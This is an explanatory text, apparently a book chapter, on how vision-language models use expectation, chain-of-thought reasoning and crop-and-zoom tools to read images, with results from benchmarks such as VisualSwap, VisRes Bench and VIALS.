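It can be reasonable to keep an answer after the detail has gone. People also rely on expectation, for example when they look for a salt shaker. When a picture is dark, blurred or partly covered, the expected answer is often the best available. In the example with odds, a viewer who answers "glass" for the blurred shelf will be right three times out of four, if their expectation matches the kitchens they see.

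Models do something similar. When Lan and colleagues blacked out exactly the area of the object, the seven models still said it was there in 67 to 94 per cent of the POPE photographs. This was a reasonable answer, since a black patch in the shape of a baseball glove on a player's hand is very probably a glove. When the researchers covered the whole rectangle around the object, which hid its outline too, the range dropped to 44 to 84 per cent, so the models had used the outline as well as the scene. Vankadaru and DuTell compare how models weigh clarity against expectation to how people give more weight to more reliable cues, though they did not test whether the models get the balance right.

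A picture can mislead when the question is about what is usual. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) uses pictures such as a blue strawberry and asks what colour strawberries usually are, and the right answer is still red.

A guess based on expectation does the most harm when the user mistakes it for an observation. Lan and colleagues offered the models "unknown" as a third answer. When heavy noise covered the photographs, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-VL-32B chose it about 80 per cent of the time, but four of the other five models almost never did. When there was no photograph, even those two never chose it.

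## When reasoning in words helps a model see, and when it hurts

A model that answers at once may pair a handle with the wrong mug, or report what is typical of similar images instead of what this one shows. Having it write out a chain of thought first usually helps with mathematics problems, including those with a diagram. Results are mixed on questions that depend on careful looking, and the reasoning sometimes makes the answers worse.

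### One question, answered two ways

The basic experiment gives a model the same image and the same question twice and changes only the instruction. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Look Light, Think Heavy*, write the two conditions as formulas. A direct answer is

*a* = *M*(*I*, *p*<sub>d</sub>, *q*),

where *M* is the model, *I* the image, *q* the question, *p*<sub>d</sub> an instruction to answer directly, and *a* the answer. With a chain of thought it becomes

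*r*, *a* = *M*(*I*, *p*<sub>c</sub>, *q*),

where *p*<sub>c</sub> is an instruction to think first and *r* is the text of the reasoning. The effect of reasoning is the accuracy in the second condition minus the accuracy in the first. Because the model writes *r* before *a*, the answer can draw on everything in the reasoning, including its mistakes.

Jin and colleagues ran this comparison with 14 ordinary models from 2024 and 2025, such as GPT-4.1, on 12 tasks with at least 200 questions each. Reasoning raised average accuracy by 6.1 percentage points on mathematics, 4.9 on questions involving several images and 2.9 on science. It lowered accuracy by 4.6 points on drawing a box around a named object, 4.8 on counting and 3.3 on questions that need everyday knowledge about what is in the picture. On logic puzzles and puzzles that follow a procedure, reasoning tended to help larger models and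 hurt smaller ones.

These effects are small. A loss of 4.8 points on 200 counting questions is about ten questions per model, which could be chance for any one model. Averaging over 14 models makes the result more reliable, but they all answered the same 200 questions, so an oddity in those questions would affect every model's score.

Some of the examples in Jin and colleagues' paper suggest why the tasks differ. In one mathematics problem, four angles marked *x*/6, *x*/4, *x*/3 and *x*/2 lie side by side along a straight line, and the task is to find *x*. Qwen2.5-VL-72B chose 168 when it answered directly. With a chain of thought, it wrote the fractions as twelfths, found that 15*x*/12 = 180, and got the right answer, 144. After reading the four fractions and the straight line from the picture, the model only has to do algebra.

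In a counting problem, Qwen2.5-VL-7B was shown a picture of nine objects. It listed seven in words, starting with a purple bicycle, a yellow car and a blue scooter, and answered seven. The count matched the list, but the list was incomplete. In a third example, InternVL3-38B had to draw a box around a pink shirt. It reasoned that the box should run from the top of the wearer's head to the bottom of the trousers, which would enclose the whole person.

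Reasoning in words can also lead a model to a wrong answer on a question it gets right when answering directly. In one puzzle, a hexagon was divided into six triangles, five containing the numbers 6, 4, 7, 1 and 9 and one left empty. The missing number is 3, which makes three pairs that each add up to ten. GPT-4o gave 3 when it answered directly, but in its chain of thought it tried other pairings, then sums of three, then averages, and settled on 8.

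### Why a long chain may lose the picture

The usual explanation for such losses is that the model encodes the image only once, while its text keeps growing. An early description such as "seven objects" is short, clear and easy to reuse, so the model relies less and less on the image tokens, even though they are still available.

To test whether models use images less as they reason, Jin and colleagues divided each chain of thought into ten equal parts and had GPT-4.1 mark expressions of doubt about the model's logic or its reading of the picture. Doubts about the logic became more common until about the middle of the chain and then rarer, while doubts about the picture became steadily rarer from the start. When the researchers covered the crucial part of the picture with a mosaic, both kinds of doubt appeared more often in the reasoning models' chains of thought, but the models still seldom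 declined to answer.

The researchers also measured attention, which in Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking moved away from the image and towards the model's own text as the chain grew. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because some of the shift comes from the chain's length alone. The attention weights at each step add up to a fixed total, which is spread over more tokens as the chain grows. Suppose a picture takes up 1,296 tokens and the question 50, and the model weights all tokens equally. The picture gets 96 per cent of the weight at the start of the chain and 43 per cent after 1,650 thinking tokens.

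A better test is to interrupt the reasoning and make the model answer immediately. *More Thought, Less Accuracy?* (Tian, Zou and colleagues, 2025) did this to three small reasoning models at various points in their chains. Accuracy rose early in the reasoning, then levelled off and sometimes fell. On two benchmarks that depend heavily on the picture, final accuracy was more than two points below its peak, which cancelled almost all the gain from reasoning.

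They then had GPT-5 sort the wrong answers of one model, Vision-R1, by cause. It attributed 55 per cent to misreading the picture, 33 per cent to faulty logic and the rest to gaps in knowledge. In about a third of the misreadings, Vision-R1 would have answered correctly if it had stopped reasoning earlier. That figure is probably too high, as the researchers acknowledge, because they tried several stopping points and counted a case if the model was right at any of them. A model that wavers between two options would often be right at one of those points by luck.

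Tian and colleagues also tried inserting the image again at four points in the chain, and attention to it jumped each time. Accuracy was about 1.5 points higher than with ordinary reasoning. Inserting a sentence such as "I need to see the image" also helped, but less. So reduced attention to the picture does lower accuracy, but the small gain suggests that it causes only a small part of these models' errors. A model that misread a chart the first time may misread it again when the image is reinserted.

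### Changing the picture halfway through

VisualSwap, a test by Shi and colleagues, replaces the image while the model is reasoning and adds a sentence about checking it again. The model's earlier text then no longer fits the picture, and a model that really checks should notice this.

The 800 pairs of images come from four benchmarks of mathematics and college-level questions, 200 from each. People used an image generator to edit each original so that the same question had a different answer, for example by changing a value the answer depends on. Both images in a pair have the same resolution, so they produce the same number of image tokens. When the models saw the two versions separately, their scores differed by at most 6.3 points, so the edited images were not much harder.

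Shi and colleagues tested 15 models with downloadable weights, most of them in both an ordinary version and one trained to think at length. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for five pairs, first without a swap and then after one.

| Model | Ordinary, no swap | Ordinary, after swap | Thinking, no swap | Thinking, after swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 69.1 | 46.6 | 76.0 | 36.6 |
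| Qwen3-VL-32B | 79.6 | 61.8 | 84.9 | 36.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 81.1 | 61.3 | 88.8 | 34.1 |
| ERNIE-4.5-VL-28B | 63.3 | 29.0 | 79.9 | 19.6 |
| Kimi-VL-A3B | 48.4 | 21.4 | 69.8 | 27.4 |

The thinking version of ERNIE fell the most, by 60.3 points. Every thinking version scored higher than its ordinary counterpart without a swap and lost more when the picture changed. Shi and colleagues describe the thinking models as nearly three times as vulnerable, but in these five pairs their falls were 1.6 to 2.7 times as large as those of the ordinary models. Larger size did not reduce the loss either. The thinking version of Qwen3-VL lost 39.4 points at its smallest size and 54.6 at its largest.

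The length of the reasoning seems to be an important part of the problem. Accuracy fell steadily as the researchers kept more of the original chain before the swap, from the first quarter to the first half to the first three quarters.

Although the researchers forced the checking sentence on the models, models often write such sentences themselves. In the two Qwen3-VL models that Shi and colleagues examined, the sentences appeared in 87 to 97 per cent of answers, though the ordinary versions needed a prompt to produce them. When the picture was swapped where these sentences appeared, accuracy was lower than before or about the same.

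When the user sent a new message asking the model to check the picture, the smallest Qwen3-VL thinking model's score rose from 36.6 to 67.5 per cent, compared with 76.0 without a swap. The same request brought the largest thinking model almost back to its normal score. The earlier reasoning was still in the conversation, so its length alone can't explain the failure. Attention to the image rose about twice as much after the user's message as after the model's own sentence. If users doubt an answer, sending a new message that asks the model to check the picture is therefore likely to help more than the model's own statement in its reasoning that it will check.

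Shi and colleagues also doubled the weight on the image tokens after the swap, which raised the smallest thinking model's score from 36.6 to 54.8 per cent. More attention to the image therefore improved the answers, which measurements of attention alone could not establish. The increase closed less than half of the gap, so attention explains only part of it.

The swap is artificial. In ordinary use the picture stays the same and what a model has already written about it is usually right, so relying on that text is often sensible. It becomes a problem when the first reading is wrong. A model that overlooked two of the nine objects will rely on its list of seven, much as the models in the experiment relied on their notes about a picture that had been replaced.

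### Tests where thinking helped

In other tests, reasoning helped even when the task was mostly visual. *VisRes Bench* (Malagurski Törtei, Dahou and colleagues, 2025) uses photographs and offers four pictures as possible answers to each question, so guessing gives 25 per cent. At level 1, the model has to choose the piece that fits a gap in a photograph, or the complete version of a photograph that is mostly covered. Level 2 shows a grid of nine pictures with one missing, and one property follows a rule along each row, such as the number of dogs rising from one to three. At level 3, several properties change at once.

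The researchers ran three open models with thinking switched on and off, but compared GPT-5 only at low and high effort. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at each level.

| Model | Level 1, off | Level 1, on | Level 2, off | Level 2, on | Level 3, off | Level 3, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-VL-7B | 23.9 | 29.2 | 26.7 | 39.2 | 25.2 | 25.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 23.2 | 28.2 | 24.1 | 37.2 | 23.5 | 26.3 |
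| Qwen3-VL-30B | 23.6 | 31.2 | 28.3 | 46.8 | 24.0 | 31.4 |
| GPT-5 (low, high) | 31.4 | 32.6 | 47.0 | 49.8 | 32.9 | 34.4 |

Malagurski Törtei and colleagues conclude that thinking helped every model at every level, though MiMo-VL gained nothing at level 3. The gains of 12 to 19 points at level 2 are much larger than any average gain Jin and colleagues found.

The two results may differ partly because the models' scores without reasoning were different. Without reasoning, the open models scored about 25 per cent at nearly every level, the same as guessing, so reasoning could only raise their scores or leave them unchanged. In the counting and locating tasks, a direct answer was often right, and reasoning could change it to a wrong one. At level 1, even the improved scores stayed close to chance, whereas five people averaged about 91 per cent.

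Xu and colleagues also found clear gains when models had to judge which side of a drawing had more red circles among partly hidden shapes. The drawings came in pairs that differed just enough to reverse the answer. A model that always answers "left" gets one drawing in each pair right, so the researchers also counted how often a model got both right. Thinking raised this rate from 21.0 to 61.8 per cent on average. For the one model whose ordinary accuracy fell, the rate still rose from 15 to 34 per cent. Reasoning therefore made the models' answers depend more on the picture.

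The same experiment also showed that the models often kept reasoning after they could already give a correct answer, which the researchers found by cutting the chains short at several points. Stopping the models automatically at about the point where they could answer correctly reduced the reasoning text by about three quarters and raised accuracy by about three points on two benchmarks of everyday and scientific pictures.

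Reasoning over candidates can also help a model name things. Someone can tell at a glance that a bird is a gull but not which species it is. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) observe in *Endowing Vision-Language Models with System 2 Thinking for Fine-grained Visual Recognition* that models quickly find the likely names but confuse the closest ones. Their method, SCAN, uses a quick pass to propose candidates. Separate large models then describe the features that distinguish the confusable candidates, and describe the picture in the same terms. SCAN combines these descriptions with the quick answer, weighting them according to how uncertain that answer was. They report that SCAN did better than ten competing methods on eight standard sets of pictures.

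This is only indirect evidence that chains of thought help, because the model that sees the picture is given a list of what to look for instead of writing out its own reasoning. The list is prepared for the names the model can't tell apart. Some of the benefit may come from the additional models' knowledge of gulls.

### Gains and losses within one test

An average score can hide the fact that reasoning in words helps on some questions and hurts on others. VisReason, the benchmark introduced in *Can MLLMs Reason Beyond Language?* (2026), has 1,505 questions in ten categories, chosen because the answer has to come from the picture. Asking GPT-4o for a chain of thought raised its average score by 1.1 points. The gain came mostly from questions that require drawing conclusions from clues or finding or applying rules. Reasoning helped little or hurt on spotting differences between two pictures,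 solving spatial problems and counting patterns.

Newer models with adjustable reasoning length show a similar split. GPT-5-mini scored 28.1 per cent at low effort, 31.8 at medium and 33.2 at high. It did better at high effort than at low effort on board games (42.2 against 30.4 per cent) and counting patterns (37.0 against 15.2), but worse on Sudoku (8.0 against 15.0) and slightly worse on spatial problems. The counting scores rise in steps of about 2.2 points, so that category has only about 46 questions, and the large gain there amounts to about ten of them.

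Results varied even more widely in a test of three-dimensional shapes published in October 2026. Each object is made of 10 to 15 coloured blocks and shown to the model from two opposite sides. Twelve open models answered with thinking off and then with up to 1,024 thinking tokens. Thinking raised accuracy by 13.9 points on counting an object's colours and by 13.8 points on judging whether the object would fit in a given container, but lowered it on counting the total number of blocks. When asked how many blocks there were of each colour, the models gave a completely correct answer 0.7 per cent of the time without thinking and 1.0 per cent with it, compared with 93.3 per cent for people.

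More thinking widened the gap between counting colours and counting blocks. For two of the larger models, average accuracy on the number of colours rose from 49.0 per cent with no thinking to 59.2 per cent with 2,048 thinking tokens, then levelled off. Their average accuracy on the total number of blocks fell from 37.4 per cent with no thinking to 19.8 per cent with 4,096 tokens. In one long chain of thought about colours, a model placed the blocks on a coordinate grid and listed them, while in one about the total, a model kept going back over how the two views fitted together. The thinking condition also used prompts that broke each task into steps, so the effects can't be attributed to thinking alone.

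The researchers read 44 reasoning chains that ended in a wrong answer and found a misreading of the picture in 42. The models usually continued from the mistake instead of correcting it. The chains were not chosen at random, so the share may not be typical, but it fits the pattern in Vision-R1's errors.

### What separates the gains from the losses

Reasoning helps most on tasks where words can capture everything relevant in the picture. For example, a caption can fully convey that a diagram has four angles marked *x*/6, *x*/4, *x*/3 and *x*/2. VisReason tested how far this goes by replacing the pictures with descriptions written by another model. Qwen3-VL-32B's score fell by less than 6.4 per cent on three established benchmarks, including two that supplied VisualSwap pictures, but by 48 per cent on the VisReason benchmark. Strong results with reasoning on the older benchmarks are therefore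 weak evidence of how much it helps on tasks where a description isn't enough.

*VisRes Bench* supports this by comparing puzzles shown as photographs with the same puzzles written as text. GPT-5 answered about half of the level 2 puzzles from the photographs and 85 per cent when each cell was given as text, such as "3 blue globes". At level 3, it scored 34 per cent from photographs and 66 per cent from text. GPT-5 therefore had some trouble with the rules, but much of the difficulty lay in getting the contents of the pictures into a form it could reason about. When asked about a single cell, it named the colour correctly 97.6 per cent of the time and the number of objects 94.2 per cent, but the direction an object faced only 49.6 per cent. It solved 96 per cent of the puzzles where each row had one colour, but only 22 per cent of those where each row had one direction.

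For written reasoning to help, the model needs to be able to put what it sees into words and to read it correctly. A model can easily write "facing left", but if it has misread the direction, its chain of thought will lead to a wrong answer. Xu and colleagues' drawings met both conditions. Without written reasoning, the models could already name a marked shape's colour almost perfectly and were fairly good at the other single judgments, so the reasoning started from mostly sound readings and only had to combine them. The counting experiments with overlapping shapes met neither condition, and written reasoning helped little unless the shapes had different colours.

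Jin and colleagues measured how much the first reading matters by splitting problems into steps that need the picture and steps that don't. Models scored about 20 points lower on the steps that need the picture, and their scores on those steps were the better predictor of success on whole problems.

For the kitchen shelf, this suggests that a chain of thought should help a model judge whether there are more red mugs than blue ones, provided the mugs stand apart and the model can list them. It should do little to help the model trace the tangled cable. The model can write "the cable goes left, then under the white one", but it still has to read each crossing from the picture.

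Whether reasoning helps also depends on the model. In Jin and colleagues' tests, reasoning helped larger models on logic puzzles but hurt smaller ones, probably because larger models make fewer mistakes in a long chain. But size did not help in VisualSwap. On VisReason, the version of Qwen3-VL-8B with long thinking scored 19.0 per cent and the version without it scored 18.8. The thinking version was 10 points better on spatial problems and 9 points worse on drawing conclusions from clues. A chain of thought had almost the opposite effect on GPT-4o, so results from one model are a poor guide to which questions another will gain on.

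Training probably explains some of these differences. Developers have trained many reasoning models largely on mathematics problems, because a computer can check the answers and reward the correct ones. Jin and colleagues compared five open reasoning models with the models they were trained from and found only slight average gains across the 12 tasks. One commercial model, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, improved much more broadly, gaining 24.7 points on puzzles that follow a procedure. Jin and colleagues suspect that the open models' training overemphasized mathematics, but they did not test this by training models differently.

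Tian and colleagues changed the training to reward more than the final answer. They place true and false statements about the picture at points along the model's chain of reasoning, and the model gets an additional reward for judging them correctly. It therefore does better if it can still use the picture late in its reasoning. The resulting seven-billion-parameter model scored 2 to 4 points higher on average than strong competitors on established benchmarks. That is more than Tian and colleagues gained by inserting the image again, and it requires no additional images when the model is in use.

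## Looking again with crops, enlargements and measurements

A longer chain of thought gives a model no new information from the image. Inserting the same image again helped only a little in Tian and colleagues' test, perhaps because the model received the same image tokens twice. Cropping or enlarging part of the image gives the model different tokens, and on some tasks accuracy rises by tens of points.

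### The inspection loop

Suppose a model can't tell whether one mug on the kitchen shelf has a white handle. With tools, it can look again in a loop like this:

1. The model works out what it still needs to see, in this case the handle. This step is only text and adds nothing about the picture.
2. It chooses a region and writes down the coordinates, such as a rectangle of 400 by 300 pixels around the mug. A phrase like "the mug on the left" could fit several mugs, but coordinates pick out one place.
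3. A program cuts this region out of the original photograph, which still holds the detail that shrinking removed, and enlarges or rotates the crop if the model has asked for that.
4. The vision encoder turns the crop into new image tokens, which join the end of the sequence. The handle now spreads over more than one patch.
5. The model makes another pass with the old and new tokens together. It either answers or goes back to step 1, and what it has just seen can change where it looks next.

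The program can also return numbers, such as the height of a line in pixels or the colour of a point. These are usually more exact than a model's own estimate, but they are only useful if the program measured the right thing.

### From V* to current products

Wu and Xie (2023), in *V**, built an early system of this kind because vision encoders at the time accepted only small images. Their encoder took 224 by 224 pixels, while the photographs in their test averaged 2,246 by 1,582. When a photograph of that size is shrunk to fit, an object 40 pixels wide becomes about four pixels wide.

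In Wu and Xie's system, a language model first judges whether it can answer from the whole picture. If it can't, it lists the objects it needs to see, and a second model tries to locate each one. When the second model isn't confident, it produces a map of the most promising regions. If no region stands out, the system prompts that model for the place where such an object would usually be. It then cuts the picture into pieces, usually quarters, and searches the most promising first, dividing further until it finds the object or the pieces become too small. The first model answers using the crops and their positions, which are kept in a store that Wu and Xie call visual working memory. They linked this kind of search to Kahneman's System 2 and described it as a visual counterpart to chain of thought.

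The test had 191 questions about small details, such as the colour of an object. People scored 99.0 per cent, and guessing would give 36.0. GPT-4V, an OpenAI model, scored 55.0 per cent and the new system 75.4. Wu and Xie also tested a similar language model with the same training but no search, and it scored 45.0. With standard object detectors instead of the step-by-step search, the system scored between 62 and 63 per cent, about 13 points lower than with the search. The search took 4.65 steps on average to reach an object, compared with 6.62 for the best method that went through the pieces in a fixed order.

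In April 2025 OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini, which could crop, enlarge and rotate a picture during their chain of thought, without a separate search model. According to OpenAI's *Thinking with images* (2025), this approach scored 95.7 per cent on Wu and Xie's test. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks what is written in a photographed notebook. o3 opens the picture, finds the text upside down, rotates the picture and crops the lower part to read it.

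OpenAI also listed weaknesses. The models sometimes made unnecessary tool calls, and they could misread a picture even after a useful crop. When they tried the same problem several times, they might take different approaches, some of which led to wrong answers. OpenAI has since removed both models from ChatGPT, but newer models still show the same weaknesses in tests.

Models now look again at images as part of much longer jobs. *Introducing the Multimodal Knowledge Agent benchmark* (Doshi and Caine, 2026) presents Google's test of how agents, models that work through a task in many steps with tools, handle visually complex work. The 200 tasks start from files such as architectural drawings, engineering schematics and clinical scans, and the agent has to deliver a finished piece of work, such as a spreadsheet or a marked-up image. It can run code and view images for up to 250 turns. *Multimodal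 Knowledge Agent (MKA) benchmark* (2026) reports the first results, from Artificial Analysis, the independent testing firm that runs the leaderboard. On the harder marking criteria, Claude Fable 5.2 earned 57 per cent of the credit, Gemini 4 Carbon 54 and Claude Opus 5.5 53. These scores cover everything from reading the drawing to laying out the slides, so they don't separately measure how well the models look at images.

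Scale Labs runs a benchmark that returns edited images to the model as it reasons and limits it to 20 tool calls per task.

### One protein spot, three inspections

Questions about scientific images give a closer view of how models inspect a picture, because each has a short answer that depends on reading the image correctly. *VIALS* (Lau, Udumulla and colleagues, 2026) contains 161 questions about images that biologists work with, such as photographs of cells and diagrams of DNA. Scientists with experience in the field wrote the questions, and others answered them independently as a check. *VIALS-AA* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports how current models do on these questions when they can run code and view images, and shows step by step what some of them did.

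One question is about a gel, which biologists use to separate proteins by weight. An electric field pulls the proteins through the gel, and lighter ones travel further, so a protein's height in the picture shows its weight in kilodaltons (kDa). Models have to find protein spot 22 and give the range of weights it falls in. The spot is faint, and the number 22 is printed slightly above it with an arrow. The correct answer is 40 to 50 kDa.

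GPT-6 Astra opened the image, enlarged it to four times its width and height, looked at the enlargement and answered correctly. It took six turns and measured nothing. The original is only 412 by 409 pixels, so the enlargement can't have recovered detail lost to shrinking, but it does spread the same detail over more tokens. With patches of 32 by 32 pixels, the original makes 169 image tokens and the enlargement 2,704, provided the software doesn't shrink it again. This may be why enlarging helps even with a small image.

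Claude Sonnet 5.5 also answered correctly, in 18 turns. It enlarged the gel, cropped the area around the spot, raised the contrast, drew guide lines and measured heights in pixels. It then calculated weights from the reference bands, whose weights are known. Distance on a gel is roughly proportional to the logarithm of the weight, so for a height *y* between two bands at heights *y*<sub>1</sub> and *y*<sub>2</sub>, with weights *M*<sub>1</sub> and *M*<sub>2</sub>, the weight *M* follows from

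log *M* = log *M*<sub>1</sub> + (log *M*<sub>2</sub> − log *M*<sub>1</sub>) × (*y* − *y*<sub>1</sub>) / (*y*<sub>2</sub> − *y*<sub>1</sub>).

The table gives the results for three places in the picture.

| Place | Height, in pixels from the top | Calculated weight |
|---|---|---|
| Centre of the printed "22" | 159.0 | 53.0 kDa |
| Tip of the arrow | 168.5 | 49.7 kDa |
| Centre of the faint spot | 172.0 | 48.7 kDa |

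A second way of fitting the scale changed these weights by at most 0.3 kDa. Whether the measurement was taken at the label or the spot mattered far more, because the two lie on opposite sides of the 50 kDa level, only 13 pixels apart.

Grok 4.7 got this question wrong after 27 turns, viewing 20 images and drawing grids, reference lines and labelled pixels. In its last annotated view, it circled the printed number and the arrow's tip, and placed the tip on its 50 kDa line. It answered 50 to 70 kDa, citing the label and the arrow. Artificial Analysis concludes that it probably read the label's position instead of the protein's. For the label, 50 to 70 kDa is correct, so measuring more exactly would only have made the wrong answer look better supported. These are single attempts at one question, so they can't show that a short look is generally safer than a long one.

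### More tool calls and similar scores

The scores for all 161 questions show more clearly what extra inspection achieves. Artificial Analysis ran each question three times and counted it as solved only if the model was right every time. Gemini 4 Carbon came first with 103 questions, or 64 per cent, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 101. Claude Sonnet 5.5 made 3.6 times as many tool calls per question as GPT-6.1 Sol, but their scores were close, at 60 and 59 per cent. The average cost per question ranged from 2 cents for GPT-6 Luna to $1.77 for Grok 4.7.

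More intelligent models also tended to call fewer tools. Weaker models may need more looks to find the same detail, or may keep looking because they can't settle the question, so making a model look less often wouldn't necessarily improve it.

Models are much more accurate with tools. Lau and colleagues gave slightly older models the same questions with and without them. The models could reason in text in both conditions, so the gains come from what they could do with the image and with code. The table shows accuracy averaged over three runs, a more lenient measure than requiring a correct answer every time, and how many times more tokens the models used with tools.

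| Model | Program | Without tools, % | With tools, % | Token use with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | OpenCode | 24.4 | 65.8 | 139 times |
| Kimi K3 | OpenCode | 20.9 | 64.2 | 28 times |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | OpenCode | 26.5 | 60.7 | 432 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex | 26.5 | 49.1 | 40 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenCode | 26.5 | 40.4 | 11 times |
| GLM-4.6V | OpenCode | 10.8 | 7.0 | 10 times |

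Gains were only loosely related to the number of extra tokens. Kimi K3 gained more than Gemini 3.7 Flash with a far smaller increase in tokens, and GLM-4.6V got worse. The program that supplies the tools also matters, as GPT-5.6 Sol scored almost nine points higher in Codex than in OpenCode.

Lau and colleagues use the term "perception gap" for the part of the problem that tools can fix. The models often had the scientific knowledge but couldn't apply it to what they first made out in the image. Tools still leave an interpretation gap, since even the best agent missed about a third of the questions. In one example of a misreading, GPT-5.6 Sol, working without tools, was asked which named group most specifically contains two species of bacteria on a family tree. It went by how close things were on the page instead of following the branches. An enlargement would probably not have helped, because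 the names were readable and the mistake was about how such a diagram works.

### Correct evidence, wrong conclusion

A model can also produce the right evidence and then ignore it. Wang and Wang (2026), in *Seeing the Evidence, Missing the Answer*, gave models from Google's Gemini Flash family drawing and cropping tools for a competition on optical illusions. Part of the competition used VI-Probe, the set of classic and altered illusions on which GPT-5 had mostly given the textbook answer. The instructions listed which tools suited each kind of question, and the model could use the tools for up to ten rounds. Each tool call produced a new image and left the earlier ones unchanged, so the model could return to any of them.

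To judge whether a line was straight, the model had to draw a perfectly straight reference line at the same height and crop the area containing both lines. It nearly always put the reference line in an appropriate place. In the altered pictures, the original line visibly curved away from the reference, yet the model often still gave the familiar answer that it was straight.

The model made two opposite errors with colour measurements. When a tool returned colour codes for two patches that differed by a single step out of 256, the model identified the difference but called the colours effectively the same, and so gave the textbook answer. In other pictures, file compression had slightly changed the colours of patches that were originally identical, and the model treated the difference as real. The codes alone don't show whether a one-step difference is part of the picture or a by-product of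 saving the file. To use such a measurement, the model would need an estimate of how large a difference compression can introduce.

Wang and Wang do not count how often these patterns occurred or give scores showing how much the tools helped overall. But their observations fit the earlier finding that relevant evidence can reach a model and still have too little influence on its answer.

### Numbers for counting

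Counting is difficult in a different way, because a model has to remember which things it has already counted. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Diagnosing the Reference Gap* with 200 drawings of 5 to 47 shapes, asking, for example, how many parallelograms there were. Claude Opus 4.7 counted all the shapes correctly in 96.5 per cent of the drawings. When it was shown a crop of one shape and asked whether it was, say, a parallelogram, it was right 95.9 per cent of the time. But it counted the shapes of the requested kind correctly in only 72.0 per cent of the drawings.

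Misreading single shapes could account for a good part of the counting errors, so Chen and colleagues' conclusion that most of them don't come from missing or misreading single shapes is less certain than it looks. An average drawing has about three shapes of the requested kind. If the model misreads each of them 4.1 per cent of the time, it gets all three right in 0.959<sup>3</sup> = 88 per cent of drawings, and any mistakes about the other sixteen or so shapes would lower that figure.

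Their main experiment provides better evidence. They printed a number beside every shape and changed nothing else, so the shapes were no easier to recognize. Accuracy rose for all five models, by 6 to 17.5 points, with Claude Opus 4.7 near the bottom of the range. Without the numbers, GPT-5.4 mini mostly referred to shapes by vague descriptions such as "on the left side", and in one drawing it counted the same ellipse twice. With the numbers, it used them in 86 per cent of its answers.

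Averaged over the models, numbers raised counting accuracy by 11.3 points and grey shading inside the shapes raised it by 1.7, while a background grid lowered it by 4.1. Shading was more useful for ranking angles by size, where models sometimes measured the wrong side. Claude Opus 4.7 read a 351-degree angle as about 10 degrees, but as about 350 once shading marked which side to measure. As with the protein spot, the difficulty was in identifying what to measure. Chen and colleagues chose the marks with Ullman's visual routines in mind, and numbers serve the same purpose as his operation of marking a place as done.

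Numbers raised counting accuracy by 9 to 23.5 points in each of six versions of Qwen3-VL, the largest more than a hundred times the size of the smallest. The gain didn't shrink steadily as the models grew.

In these drawings, the researchers' program placed the numbers, and it knew where every shape was. To number the mugs on a photographed shelf, a model has to find them first. Chen and colleagues tested something closer to that task with street maps. They gave an agent running on GPT-5.5 written rules for choosing marks, example images and a script for drawing the marks, and the agent decided what to draw. On the 41 tasks where it numbered things, its score rose from 63.7 to 70.1 per cent. Over all 100 tasks, the average works out at about 76 per cent without the rules and 80 per cent with them, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

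Numbering objects also requires them to be visibly separate. Cropping has the same limit, which is why o3 stayed near chance, even with tools, on a heap of eight overlapping shapes of one colour.

### When there is no obvious place to look

Cropping works best when the first look suggests where to crop. The kitchen photograph shows roughly where the doubtful mug is, so one crop may be enough. There is no such starting point for checking that the photograph contains no glass at all. In Wu and Xie's system, a search for an absent object ends only when the remaining pieces of the image are too small to divide. People also need longer to be sure that a target is absent. The system then records in its visual working memory that the object doesn't exist in the image, and the answering model receives this as a fact, even if the search missed the object. Wu and Xie acknowledge that the search could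 miss an object that lies across the border between two pieces, because it may not be recognizable in either.

A model could instead inspect the whole picture in crops. Four crops of 2,000 by 1,500 pixels cover the 4,000 by 3,000 pixel photograph without shrinking it, at 3,888 image tokens each in Claude. Showing everything at twice that size takes 16 crops and about 62,000 tokens, which is a lot for a question that someone might expect the model to answer at a glance. The crops also need to overlap a little so that each glass appears whole in at least one of them.

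## How a model decides how long to look

Whether it is worth checking the whole kitchen photograph for a glass, crop by crop, depends on how likely a quick answer is to be wrong and how much a wrong answer would cost. A longer look pays off when

(*e*<sub>q</sub> − *e*<sub>s</sub>) × *C* > *L*,

where *e*<sub>q</sub> is the error rate of the quick answer, *e*<sub>s</sub> the error rate of the slow one, *C* the cost of an error and *L* the cost of looking longer.

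In an invented example, a quick count of the mugs is wrong 60 per cent of the time, while a careful count is wrong 20 per cent of the time and costs 2 cents more. The careful count is worth doing if an error costs more than 2 ÷ 0.4 = 5 cents. For naming the room, a longer look might lower the error rate from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent. At the same price, it is worth doing only if an error costs more than 2 ÷ 0.005 = 400 cents, or $4.

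Because the rule depends on the difference between the two error rates, a hard question is not always worth a longer look. For example, when o3 counted overlapping shapes of one colour, tools added computation but barely improved accuracy. When reasoning makes answers less accurate, the difference is negative, so the quick answer is better even if thinking requires no extra computation.

A developer can measure both error rates on questions with known answers, but a model answering a new question has to estimate how likely its quick answer is to be wrong before checking it. This is hard when the error comes from expectation, because the model already rates the expected answer as most likely. Experience helps people somewhat, since they tend to search for longer after missing a target, but a model usually gets no feedback on whether its answer to a user was right.

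Companies leave part of the decision to the developers who use their models. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* describes Claude's thinking as adaptive: the model decides whether and how much to think for each request, while the developer can set a general effort level. Amazon Web Services' *Adaptive thinking* adds that Claude almost always thinks at the default level, high, and may skip thinking on simpler problems at lower levels. A developer can therefore raise the effort when errors would be serious, but the same setting applies to every question, so the model still has to distinguish easy questions from hard ones.

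### Visual search measured in thinking tokens

Farahnaz Wick tested how models decide how long to look in *Do vision-language models search like humans?*, using the search tasks psychologists use with people. A model has no reaction time comparable to a person's, so Wick counted the tokens it used for each picture instead.

In the feature search, the target was a red T among black Ts. In the conjunction search, it was a red T among red Ls and black Ts. Each picture had 4, 8, 16 or 32 letters, and half of the pictures contained the target. There were 25 pictures of each kind. The models had to answer with one word, "yes" or "no".

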